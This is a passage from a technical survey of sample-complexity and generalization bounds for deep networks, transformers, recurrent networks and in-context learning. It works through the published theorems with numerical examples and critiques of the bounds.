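The factor 1/ε² also makes it harder to turn the cover into a bound on the excess risk. With a cover of one radius, as in the parameter-counting proof, the margin of uniform convergence would shrink only as n^(−1/4). The standard remedy, Dudley's entropy integral, uses a sequence of increasingly fine covers to write each function as a coarse approximation plus smaller and smaller corrections. If the entropy is C/ε², the corrections at every scale contribute about √(C/n), since the larger number of fine corrections exactly offsets their smaller size. The number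 of scales grows as ln n, so the total grows as √(C/n) · ln n.

### Products of norms in deep networks

Peter Bartlett showed in 1998 that limiting the size of the weights can weaken the dependence of sample complexity on width. Most bounds based on weight size grew exponentially with depth, and much of the later work tried to reduce that growth. The formulas below use two norms of the weight matrix of layer i. The Frobenius norm Fᵢ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the spectral norm sᵢ is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply the length of a vector.

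Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the gap between training and expected loss of a ReLU network by a term of order

B · 2^L · F₁F₂⋯F_L / √n

The proof removes one layer at a time. The last matrix contributes its norm F_L, as in the linear case, and removing the ReLU beneath it adds a factor of 2. A limit on the sum of all |w|^p can make a bound independent of network size only for p up to 2, even at fixed depth. Weight decay controls the sum of squares, which corresponds to p = 2, the largest p allowed. If the limit applies to each neuron separately, the bound can be independent of network size only when the limit is on the sum of the neuron's absolute weights.

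Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, replaced the Frobenius norms in the product with spectral norms. Let bᵢ be the sum, over the neurons of layer i, of the norms of their incoming weights. Up to logarithms, their bound for classifiers with margin γ is

(B / γ√n) · s₁s₂⋯s_L · [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

The proof applies Maurey's lemma to whole weight matrices and tracks how the error in each layer grows in the layers above. One can also measure bᵢ from a fixed reference matrix, such as the identity for a residual network. When the reference is zero, each ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is at least 1, so the bracket is at least L^(3/2). The bound is then useless once L exceeds about n^(1/3), even if every layer preserves the length of its input.

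Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced the factor 2^L to √L. They bounded the average of the maximum by the logarithm of an average of exponentials and removed the layers inside that logarithm. The factors of 2 then contribute L · ln 2 instead of 2^L, and a suitable scaling of the exponent leaves a square root:

Rad ≤ B · (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) · F₁F₂⋯F_L / √n

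A second version of the bound does not depend on the depth L if the product of the norms stays fixed, but it shrinks only as n^(−1/4). A network with one neuron per layer shows why such a version should exist. It computes the same functions as a single ReLU neuron, however deep it is, so its sample complexity cannot depend on L.

The product can still be large despite these improvements. An example is a network of nine 100 × 100 rotation matrices followed by a single output neuron whose incoming weights have norm 1. The network has ReLU between its layers and takes inputs of norm 1, and no layer can lengthen a signal. The table gives the factor that multiplies 1/ε² in the number of examples, ignoring constants, logarithms and the margin.

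| Bound | Factor | Value for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 4^L · F₁²⋯F_L² | 10²⁴ |
| Golowich and colleagues | L · F₁²⋯F_L² | 10¹⁹ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | spectral product and bracket, squared | 7.4 million |
| Parameter counting | W | 90,100 |

A 100 × 100 rotation has a Frobenius norm of 10, so each of the nine layers multiplies the first two factors by 100. The spectral product is 1, so the third bound is large only because it sums over the neurons in each layer and grows with depth.

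Golowich and colleagues proved that the product of norms is generally unavoidable. When the Frobenius norms are limited, the Rademacher complexity can be at least a constant times B · F₁⋯F_L/√n. When only the spectral norms are limited, this lower bound gains a factor of the square root of the width, so no bound that uses only spectral norms can be independent of network size. As with unstable state-space models, the product appears because the outputs can be large, and it does not affect the parameter-counting bound for a loss between 0 and 1.

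The norms do carry information that W lacks. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images with true labels and then with random ones. W was the same in both cases, but the product of spectral norms was larger for the random labels and closely followed the gap between test and training error. During training, this product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed that growth. Weight decay did not visibly improve the normalised margins.

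### Where the two kinds of bound cross

A linear classifier with C classes and d inputs has a C × d weight matrix. According to *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, the best norm-based bound requires on the order of F²B²/ε² samples, where F is the matrix's Frobenius norm and B bounds the input norm. Parameter counting requires C · d/ε², and both figures ignore logarithmic factors. If every weight is +1 or −1 and the inputs have norm 1, then F² = C · d and the two bounds agree. For ten classes and a 224 × 224 colour image, F² and C · d are both about 1.5 million.

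Shrinking all the entries to about ±0.008 reduces F to 10 and the norm-based factor to 100, while the parameter count stays at 1.5 million. Larger inputs increase the norm-based factor. If each of the 150,528 pixel values is +1 or −1, B² is 150,528, and the norm-based factor for the matrix with entries of ±1 is 150,528 times the parameter count.

For a single output, the constants are simple enough to calculate where the two bounds cross. The table assumes inputs of norm 1, an excess risk of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1 per cent. Its last column gives the number of weights at which the parameter-counting bound, with the same norm limit inside its logarithm, requires the same n.

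| Norm limit R | Examples, norm-based bound | Weights at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54,000 | 21 |
| 100 | 4.1 million | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 401 million | 114,000 |

With more weights than this, the norm-based bound is better. Where the two bounds are equal, the mean squared weight times B² is roughly half the logarithm in the parameter-counting bound, or between 5 and 9 here. Norm-based bounds are therefore better for a wide linear predictor unless the weights or inputs are large. This may not hold for deeper networks, because norms multiply across layers while parameter counts add.

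Parameter-counting bounds are also better at high accuracy. Under the fast rate, they require about W · ln(n)/ε examples, while the norm-based bound still requires R²B²/ε². For R = 10, B = 1 and W = 1,000, the parameter-counting bound is smaller when ε is below roughly 0.007, ignoring constants.

### Between counting and norms: rank

As with convolutional filters, low rank reduces the parameter count of a matrix, from m² to about 2mr for width m and rank r. Trained matrices seldom have exactly low rank, but many of their singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its independent directions, are very small. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* measures a matrix by S, the sum of the p-th powers of its singular values. As p approaches 0, S approaches the rank, and for p = 2 it is the squared Frobenius norm.

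The proof splits each matrix at a threshold. Only a limited number of singular values can exceed it, so the part with the large ones has low rank, and a parameter count covers it. The part with the small ones has a small Frobenius norm, and a norm-based cover suffices. With the best threshold, the metric entropy of a layer with d inputs and m outputs is, up to logarithms, of order

(m + d) · S^(2/(p+2)) · (B/ε)^(2p/(p+2))

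Suppose that m = d = 1,000, B = 1, ε = 0.001 and the singular values are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The matrix has full rank, so the expression is 2 million at p = 0. A purely norm-based cover gives 1.1 million. At p = 1/2, S is 7.5 and the expression is about 159,000, well below both.

For a network with L layers of width m and rank r, the sample complexity at p = 0 is of order m · r · L². Counting parameters at full rank gives m² · L², so with a width of 1,000 and a rank of 50 the low-rank bound is 20 times smaller. One factor of L in both bounds comes from the logarithm. For larger p, the bound is also multiplied by the product of spectral norms raised to a power below 1. The bound holds for all values of p at once, so one can choose p after training, separately for each layer.

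Ledent, Alves and Lei, who proved this result, tested it on two image datasets, comparing only the leading terms of the bounds and ignoring constants and logarithms. On handwritten digits, they trained fully connected networks with hidden widths between 300 and 700, using strong weight decay and extra linear layers to encourage low rank. As the width grew, accuracy and the generalisation gap stayed the same, and the rank-based bound rose more slowly than the other bounds.

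On CIFAR-10, they trained networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers, varying the width of the fully connected layers from 100 to 1,000 and fixing all spectral norms at 1. The parameter-counting bound grew in proportion to the width. For moderate values of p, the new bound grew at the same rate up to a width of 300, then stayed nearly flat until 700, like the test error, before rising again. The best p was often zero for the convolutional layers, which have few weights, and usually larger for the fully connected layers. They acknowledge that the bounds are vacuous for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively.

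### Norm-based bounds for transformers

A norm-based bound for a transformer can depend on T in a way that a cover for all inputs does not. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* covers the functions that compute the attention scores and the values, and uses the softmax inequality to bound the output error caused by errors in the scores. The cover has to match these functions at every token of every training sequence, or n · T points in all. For linear functions of bounded norm, the entropy grows only as the logarithm of the number of points, which gives the factor ln T. Adding up errors over the tokens would instead give a factor of T.

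*Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* avoids the n · T points by applying Maurey's lemma to the weight matrix, written as one long vector. If two matrices are within ε in Frobenius norm, their outputs differ by at most ε‖x‖ for every x, so the number of tokens doesn't matter. The lemma requires a limit on the sum of all absolute weights, whereas the earlier paper limits a sum of column norms. For a matrix of width m whose entries all have the same size, the first sum is √m times the second, which multiplies the required n by m. At a width of 768, this increase is much larger than the saving from removing the logarithm, since ln T is only about 14 for a million tokens.

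Trauger and Tewari proved this bound and also tested it on sequences of zeros and ones, where the label was the majority among nine fixed positions. They trained a one-layer transformer with two heads on 300 sequences, at lengths from 20 to 200, with five runs at each length. Neither the largest generalisation gap nor the largest sum of absolute weights showed a trend with length. This supports the assumption that the weight limits need not grow with T, but only over a tenfold range and on one simple task.

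Both bounds grow exponentially with depth. In the version without T, each layer contributes a factor of v(1 + 4q), where v is the product of the spectral norms of the value and output matrices and q is the spectral norm of the combined query and key matrix. If all these norms are 1, each factor is 5. Because n grows with the square of each factor, the eleven factors in a twelve-layer network multiply n by 2.4 × 10¹⁵. A parameter-counting bound has nearly the same factors inside its logarithm, where they add about 18 per weight.

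Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, sought an excess risk of order 1/n instead of 1/√n. They use the offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts β · f(xᵢ)² from each term ξᵢf(xᵢ) before taking the maximum. For a function with large values, the subtraction then outweighs the gain from matching the signs. For transformers with low-rank matrices, they obtain a bound of order 1/n times a sum over the matrices, where each matrix contributes its rank times a logarithm and a constant that has to include the matrix's width. The input length T affects the bound only through the norm of the whole input sequence, which appears inside the logarithm.

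The theorem is too broad because it covers the absolute loss, for which its 1/n rate fails. Suppose n is 10,000 and every label is 1 with probability 0.505 and 0 otherwise, whatever the input. In about 16 per cent of samples, most labels are 0, so ERM predicts 0 and has an excess risk of 0.01. If the probability moves suitably closer to one half as n grows, the average excess risk is proportional to 1/√n. The 1/n rate therefore needs a further condition on the loss, such as the Bernstein condition. The norm-based version also uses the logarithm of the metric entropy where the derivation requires the entropy itself, and correcting this leaves a rate of only n^(−1/3).

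*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (May 2026) extends the split between large and small singular values to transformers. The table compares the leading term of each bound, before division by √n, for L layers of width m and rank r. The numbers are for L = 12, m = 768 and r = 64, on the favourable assumption that the factor per layer is 1.

| Limit on the weights | Leading term | Value | Dependence on T |
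|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of column norms (2021) | L^(3/2) · √(rm) | 9,200 | logarithmic |
| Sum of absolute weights (2023) | L^(3/2) · m · √r | 255,000 | none |
| Rank (2026) | √(rLm) | 768 | logarithmic |

The first two rows use the largest norms that a matrix of this rank and spectral norm can have, so the bounds may be smaller for particular trained matrices. If the factor per layer is larger than 1, its L-th power multiplies the first two rows but not the third. Without a limit on the rank, r equals m and the third row becomes m√L, which is the square root of the parameter count up to a constant.

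Sakai and Imaizumi, who proved the 2026 bound, applied its leading term to BERT Miniatures, a published set of small BERT language models. As depth or width increased, their term grew more slowly than the one based on column norms. They optimised p for each matrix, and the best value was always 0, so the best bound came from counting parameters after allowing for rank. Part of the reason is that each attention head in these models has a rank of at most 64. The singular values of the feedforward matrices fell off more slowly, and any gain from a positive p was smaller than the increase from the additional factors for depth and width.

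## One retrieval task learned by three architectures

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues compared transformers, recurrent networks and fully connected networks on a single task. They proved upper bounds on n where an architecture does well and lower bounds where it does badly.

### The task

An input is a sequence of T tokens. Token i carries a vector x_i of d numbers and a list of q positions. The correct output at position i is a function g of the vectors at the listed positions, with the same g for every i. For example, suppose five tokens carry one number each, 3, 8, 1, 6 and 4, and g is the average. If the first token lists positions 2 and 4, the first output is 7. The lists change from one sequence to the next, so the relevant positions are not fixed. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues call this q-sparse token regression, because q is much smaller than T.

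In the simple version, all tokens in a sequence carry the same list, so all T outputs are equal. In both versions, g is close to a two-layer ReLU network with m_g hidden neurons, and the token values have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The difficulty is therefore mostly in retrieving the right tokens. The table shows how the number of training sequences needed depends on T.

| Architecture | Simple version | Full version |
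|---|---|---|
| Transformer with q heads | at most powers of ln T | at most powers of ln T |
| Recurrent network | at most powers of ln T | at least a power of T |
| Fully connected first layer | at least T · d | at least T · d |

### How a transformer retrieves the tokens

Each position j has a code, a unit vector whose inner product with any other position's code lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Vectors with on the order of ln T entries, all of equal size and with random signs, have this property. Token i carries its own code and the codes of the q positions on its list.

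Each head handles one entry of the list. Its score for token j is the inner product of the requested code and token j's code, multiplied by a number s. The requested token scores s and every other token scores at most s/2, so the other tokens together receive a weight of at most T · e^(−s/2). Keeping this bound below 1 per cent requires an s of about 23 for a thousand tokens and 37 for a million. The feedforward layer then receives nearly exact copies of the q requested vectors and computes g.

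For ERM with a hard limit on the weights, the estimation error is at most of order

√( (m_g · q · (d + q) + q³ + q · d²) / n )

times a norm factor and powers of ln(nT). With q = 2, d = 10 and m_g = 100, the bracket is 2,400 + 8 + 200 = 2,608. An estimation error of 0.1 then takes about 260,000 sequences, ignoring constants, logarithms and the norm factor. The norm factor comes from the range of the squared loss. It is of order q · d, or 20 here, if the weights needed to represent g are of moderate size, and it would multiply n by 400. Clipping the network's output removes it. The risk bound also includes the error of the m_g neurons in approximating g, which more data cannot reduce.

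The bracket is a parameter count with the logarithms left out. If the codes have c entries, each token has D = d + (q + 1) · c numbers. The heads have q · D² weights, and the feedforward layer has about m_g · q · D. If c is 5 ln T, rounded down, as in the experiment described below, the network has about 47,000 weights for a thousand tokens, which is 18 times the bracket, and about 138,000 for a million tokens. A thousandfold increase in length therefore roughly triples W.

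T also has a logarithmic effect through the score multiplier s and through the largest token norm in the training set. As in the earlier covers, the softmax inequality keeps the error from being multiplied by the number of tokens. The proof can also use a norm-based cover, built with Maurey's lemma, for the attention matrices. In the example, this cover contributes about 4,000 to the bracket, compared with 208 for parameter counting, again ignoring logarithms and constants.

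### Why too few heads fail

A head returns a weighted average, and an average of two numbers does not determine both of them. Suppose the output is a² + b² for two requested numbers a and b, and a single head returns (a + b)/2. Since a² + b² = ((a + b)² + (a − b)²)/2, the network can compute the (a + b)² term but has no information about the (a − b)² term. No feedforward layer can recover a − b from the average, so more training data does not help.

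Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for any q. The output is the shifted and scaled sum of the squares of the q requested numbers, and half of the tokens request the same q positions. A network with H heads has risk at least 1 − H/q, even if it is fitted to the true distribution. Predicting a constant at the positions that make these requests gives a risk of 1, so when q = 2, one head removes at most half of the error there.

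This bound assumes that the attention scores do not compare position codes with token values. Without that assumption, the scores can contain information about the values, and the lower bound weakens to 1 − H(q + d)/(qd). For q = 2 and d = 10, one head still leaves a risk of at least 0.4, but for q = d = 10, the bound excludes only networks with fewer than five heads. The abstract's claim that a transformer can learn the task if and only if it has at least q heads is stronger than what this general bound proves. The result also depends on g being nonlinear. If g is the plain average, one head with a carefully designed encoding is enough.

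### Why a fully connected first layer needs T · d examples

A fully connected network reads the sequence as one vector x of T · d numbers and multiplies it by a weight matrix. The lower bound places conditions only on this first layer. The later layers can have any width and design and can receive the position lists in any encoding.

The task is the simple version with q = 1. The entries of x are independent standard Gaussians, and the label is the inner product of the requested token with a fixed unit vector u, which the network has to learn. Always predicting zero has a risk of 1.

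Let w be the weights of one first-layer neuron. The input x affects the network only through products such as w · x, so the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to w is a number times that example's x. At a stationary point of training with weight decay of strength λ, the gradient of the training loss plus λw is zero, so w is a weighted sum of the n training inputs. Minimum-norm ERM also makes w a weighted sum of the training inputs, because any part of w perpendicular to all of them would add to the norm without changing the training loss.

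The smallest example has T = 2, d = 1 and one training input, (3, 4). Every first-layer neuron then has weights proportional to (3, 4), so the network's output on a new input (a, b) depends on a and b only through 3a + 4b. The best prediction from this value has an expected squared error of 0.64 if the target is a and 0.36 if it is b, an average of 0.5.

In general, the training inputs span n of the T · d dimensions, and the label depends on one direction in this space, given by u and the requested position. Averaged over all choices of both, a fraction n/(Td) of the squared length of this direction lies in the span. The rest of the label is independent of everything the first layer passes on, so for some u

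risk ≥ 1 − n/(Td)

For T = 1,000 and d = 10, the risk is at least 0.5 with 5,000 examples. Reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 9,000 examples.

The network class contains good solutions, so the limit comes from the learning rule. For example, a first layer with T · d neurons and the identity as its weight matrix passes on x unchanged, and the later layers can be the transformer described above. With fewer than T · d examples, neither weight decay nor minimum-norm ERM can return the identity matrix, because its rows do not all lie in the span of the training inputs.

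Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, had already proved a similar limit for gradient descent without weight decay. In their task, the target is always the same one of the d input numbers, and the inputs are mutually perpendicular rows of a matrix. The limit holds for any network with a fully connected first layer whose starting weights are zero or come from a distribution that rotation leaves unchanged. For inputs of zeros and ones, the average squared error after n examples is at least ¼ · (1 − n/(d − 1)). Always predicting 1/2 gives an error of ¼.

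A much simpler, linear network avoids this limit. It passes each input number through its own chain of two weights and adds up the results. The two weights act as the square of a single number, whose gradient is proportional to its current size, so large weights grow faster than small ones. This favours solutions that use few inputs. Gradient descent on this network has an error of order ln(d)/n. For d = 8,192 and n = 500, ln(d)/n is 0.018, while the fully connected network's error is at least 0.23.

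The two bounds of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues do not prove that the transformer needs fewer examples at moderate sequence lengths. When q = 1 and g is linear, two hidden neurons are enough to compute g. With codes of 5 ln T entries, the transformer's bound for an estimation error of 0.1 is 100 · W examples, ignoring constants and the norm factor. This is below the fully connected network's 9T only when the sequences have more than about 190,000 tokens. The transformer may need far fewer examples than this, since the error bound shrinks only as 1/√n. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues put the information-theoretic minimum at order q · d.

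### Recurrent networks on the simple version

The recurrent network in this comparison reads the sequence in both directions and has a forward state and a backward state at every position. A small feedforward network computes the output from the two states and the current token.

The simple version suits such a network because every token carries the same list. At each step, the network checks whether the current position is on the list and, if so, copies the token into the state. It needs to store only q · d numbers, or 20 for q = 2 and d = 10.

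If the comparison and the copying were only approximate, small errors at every step could add up to a total proportional to T. The construction avoids this with an extra layer that sets small values exactly to zero, so only the q steps that find a requested token contribute an error.

At each step, the new state is the old state plus an update. To bound the estimation error, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues require that a change in the old state alter the update by at most 1/T times the size of that change. A difference between two states then grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/T per step, and by a factor of less than e over T steps. Changes in the weights have an effect at every step, so their total effect is at most about eT times the effect in one step. T therefore appears as a factor inside the logarithm in the covering bound.

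This constraint has no effect on the simple version, because the update in the construction does not use the old state. The resulting n is a polynomial in d, q, m_g and ln(nT), among other quantities. The theorem does not give the polynomial's degree, so it establishes the dependence on T but does not provide a number of examples to compare with the transformer's.

### Recurrent networks on the full version

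In the full version, each position has its own list, which the network reads only on reaching that position. The two states there must therefore already contain the answer to every possible request, about T numbers in total. A transformer can instead look up the tokens directly.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove this by counting states. They take a number of random sequences that is exponential in T. With high probability, the lists of possible answers for any two of them are far apart, so a network with a small error must end up in clearly different states. Let k be the number of entries in each state and S the largest factor by which the output can magnify a change in the state, where the states have norm at most 1. A ball in k dimensions has room for only so many well-separated points. If the risk is below some fixed constant, then, up to constants,

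k · ln(1 + S²) ≥ T and S² · ln(1 + k) ≥ T

These are the volume argument and Maurey's lemma, used here as limits on storage. The network needs a state whose width is nearly proportional to T, unless S is exponentially large. S must be at least of order √T, up to a logarithm, unless the state is exponentially wide. The matrices that read the two states have 2k² entries, so at moderate weight sizes W is at least of order T², apart from logarithms. Both parameter-counting and norm-based bounds therefore grow with T.

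These bounds are only sufficient conditions. A separate theorem shows that n must grow with T for minimum-norm ERM, by comparing the weight norms of two solutions. The first memorises the training labels using only the token at each labelled position, not the states. It projects these tokens onto a line and fits a piecewise linear function through the n points, with a squared weight norm of at most order n³. The second solution generalises, which requires S to be at least of order √T. If the output network has two layers, its squared norm is then at least of order √T, again up to logarithms. As long as n³ is much smaller than √T, the memorising solution has the smaller norm, and minimum-norm ERM selects a network that fits the data but has a large risk.

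The theorem thus requires n to grow as a power of T, but this argument gives an exponent of at most 1/6, and a smaller one for deeper output networks. For a million tokens, T^(1/6) is 10. For the task with q = 1, d = 10 and a linear g, the transformer's bracket is 123, which T^(1/6) reaches only at about 3.5 trillion tokens. The result separates the two architectures in the limit of long sequences but gives almost no information about practical lengths.

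The proof also assumes that the training loss uses a single randomly chosen position in each sequence. If it used all T positions, the memorising network would have to fit nT labels. With the same construction, its squared norm could be as large as order (nT)³, far above √T, and the argument would no longer apply. However, the same failure affects weight decay if training reaches the exact minimum, because exact solutions of penalised ERM are also minimum-norm solutions.

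### The experiment

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also trained all three architectures on the task with q = 1, a linear g, d = 10 and Gaussian inputs. They used AdamW, which applies decoupled weight decay, and new sequences at each training step. They counted how many sequences each network needed before its test error fell below a threshold, averaged over five runs.

On the full version, where the threshold was 0.7, both the fully connected and the recurrent network needed many sequences when T was large. On the simple version, where the threshold was 0.02, the number of sequences the recurrent network needed was much closer to the transformer's and rose far more slowly with T than the fully connected network's. This ordering matches the theorems, and for recurrent networks the effect is much stronger than the proved lower bound.

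An error of 0.7 is only 30 per cent below that of always predicting zero, so the first test measures the start of learning. By the span argument, the learning rules it covers need at least 3T sequences to reach an error of 0.7 and at least 9.8T to reach 0.02. The argument does not cover AdamW with new data at every step, and the measured counts depend on how quickly the optimiser makes progress as well as on how much information the data contain.

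### Supplied codes and stated learning rules

The transformer's guarantee assumes that the input already contains useful codes. A token that requests position 5 carries the same vector that identifies token 5, so the head only has to match the two. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues expect earlier layers to learn such codes in practice. To keep the comparison fair, their lower bounds let the other two architectures process the lists in any way, so poor encodings do not explain why those networks fail.

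The transformer's bound does not, however, account for learning the codes. Like learned position vectors, a trainable table of codes would add weights in proportion to T. For a million tokens and c = 69, it would have 69 million entries, 500 times as many weights as the rest of the network in the example with q = 2. A fixed random table avoids this, but the designer must then apply it to the requests as well as the positions.

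The guarantee also assumes exact ERM, though in one test with T = 100, training produced attention matrices matching the theoretical construction, even with separate query and key matrices. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, proved that gradient descent trains a one-layer transformer successfully on a related task. The trained network also works on sequence lengths outside the training distribution, which the covering argument cannot guarantee. Their lower bound for fully connected networks is of a different kind, which according to Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues limits the width and does not apply to a network with at least T · d neurons in its first layer.

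Other work studies retrieval of a single token without a list of positions. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) cites earlier proofs that softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error on such a task. Linear attention fails, and linear regression on the whole sequence written as one vector does poorly.

*Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) calculates how much data regularised ERM needs when the signal's position is hidden. One token at a random position contains a signal built from a few fixed directions, and the others are pure noise. The network has to output the token with the signal. Each head has a single vector of d weights, so it must learn from the data what a relevant token looks like.

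In their analysis, n and d grow together while T and the number of heads stay fixed. The heads align with distinct signal directions only when n/d exceeds a critical value, where the test error changes abruptly in slope or level. Since W is the number of heads times d, the critical n is proportional to W. If the directions differ in strength, the heads align with the strongest first, and each weaker one requires more data. With a weak penalty and few examples, the heads can also come to differ by fitting chance patterns instead of the separate directions.

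Simulations with d = 2,000, ten tokens and two heads agreed with the calculation. The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and one of its assumptions remains unproved for this non-convex problem. Because the sequence length T is fixed, the result shows how many samples it takes to learn what to look for, but not how that number grows with T.

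## Inputs that are themselves datasets

In the retrieval task, every training sequence used the same function g, which the learner had to find, whereas in in-context learning the function changes with each sequence. A language model that reads five film reviews with their ratings and then a sixth review can often supply the missing rating without changing its weights. The input is a small dataset, and the network has to act as a learning algorithm on it.

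Theorists model this by drawing a random task, such as a vector of regression coefficients, for each prompt. They then draw T labelled examples of that task and one more input, whose label the network must predict. Pretraining fits the W weights to n such prompts.

The numbers n and T limit different parts of the error. Even the best network in the class gets only T examples of a new task, so its expected loss includes an in-context error that no amount of pretraining removes. For instance, 10 examples do not determine 20 unknown coefficients. The excess risk over that best network is the pretraining error, which depends on n and W.

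### The pretraining bound

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, proved one of the first complete guarantees of this kind. Their transformers have L layers, M heads per layer, D numbers per token and D′ hidden neurons in each feedforward network. For ERM with a limit on the weight norms and labels between −Y and Y, the pretraining error is at most of order

Y² · √( (L² · (MD² + DD′) · ι + ln(1/δ)) / n )

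where ι is the logarithm of the largest of the weight limit, the token norm and Y. Each layer has 3MD² + 2DD′ weights, so one factor of L belongs to the parameter count. The other comes from the logarithm of the sensitivity, which grows with depth as in the earlier covers.

The prompt length T does not appear in the bound because each head again averages over the tokens, this time using ReLU scores divided by T rather than softmax weights. The network also clips token norms after every layer, and its only positional information is a mark separating the labelled examples from the query. A longer prompt therefore doesn't add weights or increase the network's sensitivity.

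T returns through the size of network that the task requires. For linear regression, Bai and colleagues built a transformer in which each layer carries out one step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples. The gradient is an average over the examples, which is just what a head computes. The remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, so the number of layers has to grow only as ln T, with three heads per layer. For d coefficients and noise of variance σ², the expected loss exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at most

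κd/√n + dσ²/T

up to constants and logarithms. Here κ measures how unevenly the inputs vary in different directions. For a fixed pretraining error, the number of tasks is thus nearly independent of the prompt length. With κ = 1 and d = 20, a pretraining error of 0.1 takes 40,000 prompts, ignoring constants and logarithms, whether each contains 100 examples or 10,000.

The in-context error falls as prompts get longer, so matching it requires a larger n. Setting the two terms equal gives n of order κ²T²/σ⁴. Bai and colleagues state that order κ²T/σ² is enough, which is less than their own bound requires. A fast rate would replace T² with d · T.

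The same method covers other problems. The table leaves out constants, noise levels and, except in the second column, logarithms.

| Task in the prompt | Layers | Heads per layer | Pretraining error | In-context error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | ln T | 3 | d/√n | d/T |
| Linear regression, s nonzero coefficients | 1 + d/T | 2 | d(1 + d/T)/√n | s/T |
| Linear regression, K possible noise levels | ln T | K | K^(3/2) · d/√n | 1/T^(1/3) |
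| Logistic regression | ln T | d³T | √(d⁵T/n) | d/T |

In the second row, longer prompts make pretraining easier because the network needs fewer layers when T is large compared with d. In the third row, the transformer splits the prompt into training and validation parts, fits the regression with K different penalties, and keeps the fits that best predict the validation part.

Bai and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on tasks with 20 coefficients and between 10 and 40 examples per prompt. Most runs used 19.2 million prompts. The transformers matched the best standard method on four of five tasks, and on the fifth, sparse regression, they still did better than least squares.

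### When longer prompts need larger networks

Logistic regression is the exception in the table. A few ReLU heads compute the gradient of the squared loss exactly, but the gradient of the logistic loss is a smooth curve, and approximating it to within η takes on the order of 1/η² heads. The proof requires η to be about 1/√T, so the number of heads grows in proportion to T, and the parameter count, the entropy and the sufficient number of tasks all grow with it. With d = 20 and T = 40, a pretraining error of 0.1 takes about 13 billion prompts before constants and logarithms, and a hundred times as many at T = 4,000.

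This growth may come from the construction rather than the problem, and nonparametric regression shows how much the construction matters. The task is any function of d variables with smoothness α, and the best possible error from T noisy examples is of order T^(−2α/(2α+d)). *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners* (Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki, 2024) splits the risk into a pretraining part that depends on the number of tasks and a part that depends on the prompt. Its transformer writes the unknown function as a combination of fixed basis functions and estimates the coefficients from the prompt. More examples justify more basis functions, so W grows as T^(d/(2α+d)).

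Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, reach the same rate with W of order ln T. Their transformer fits a polynomial only around the query, giving nearby examples more weight, and finds the coefficients in about ln T steps of gradient descent. The polynomial's degree depends on the smoothness, not on T, so longer prompts require more layers but no extra width. For α = 1, d = 4 and a million examples, ignoring constants, this construction needs on the order of 14 parameters, the basis construction 10,000, and a 2025 construction based on kernel averages a million.

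The number of tasks that suffices for the network of Ching and colleagues is of order

T^(2α/(2α+d)) · (ln T)³

In the example, this is about 3,300 prompts for T = 1,000 and 264,000 for T = 1,000,000. The power of T is the reciprocal of the target error, which falls from 0.1 to 0.01 over this range. Apart from logarithms, n grows because the target becomes stricter, not because the prompts are longer. Ching and colleagues proved the result for linear attention and state that softmax attention requires only minor changes.

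Harder tasks bring the powers of T back. In *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (September 2026), Seo and Kim consider inputs that lie close to one of several curves or surfaces of different dimensions, whose number may grow with T. A network that predicts well has to work out the local shape from the prompt before it fits a function along it. Seo and Kim bound the metric entropy by a constant times

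T^c · (1 + ln(en))

for some exponent c. The softmax inequality keeps the length out of the sensitivity here too, so the power of T comes from the network's width. The pretraining error is at most of order T^c · ln(n)/n, and the number of tasks that suffices is of order T^c · ln(T) divided by the target error.

They do not give a value for c, but it could be very large. Their network compares candidate shapes from a grid stored in its weights. For curves in three-dimensional space and functions with smoothness between 1 and 2, the bound on the grid's size is of order T²³. The condition is sufficient for their construction, but no lower bound shows that pretraining needs nearly that many tasks.

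Seo and Kim prove that, for the hardest distributions of tasks, no number of pretraining tasks reduces the in-context error below the best rate for T examples. This lower bound does not hold for every distribution, because if every task is the zero function, a network can learn to output zero and needs no examples in the prompt.

### Tasks that resemble one another

Between these extremes, tasks differ but have something in common, and pretraining can supply some of the information that the prompt would otherwise have to provide. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, use a covering number for the set of tasks to measure how much the tasks have in common. If covering all possible task functions to within r takes about r^(−a) functions, the family has dimension a. A network can store such a cover in its weights, use the prompt to find the stored functions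 closest to the new task, and average their values at the query.

To come within ε, their transformer needs about T² · ε^(−p) parameters, with p = a + 3d/α, where d is now the dimension of the set of inputs. Up to logarithms, the expected squared error of ERM is at most of order

max( T^(−1/3), (T²/n)^(2/(p+2)) )

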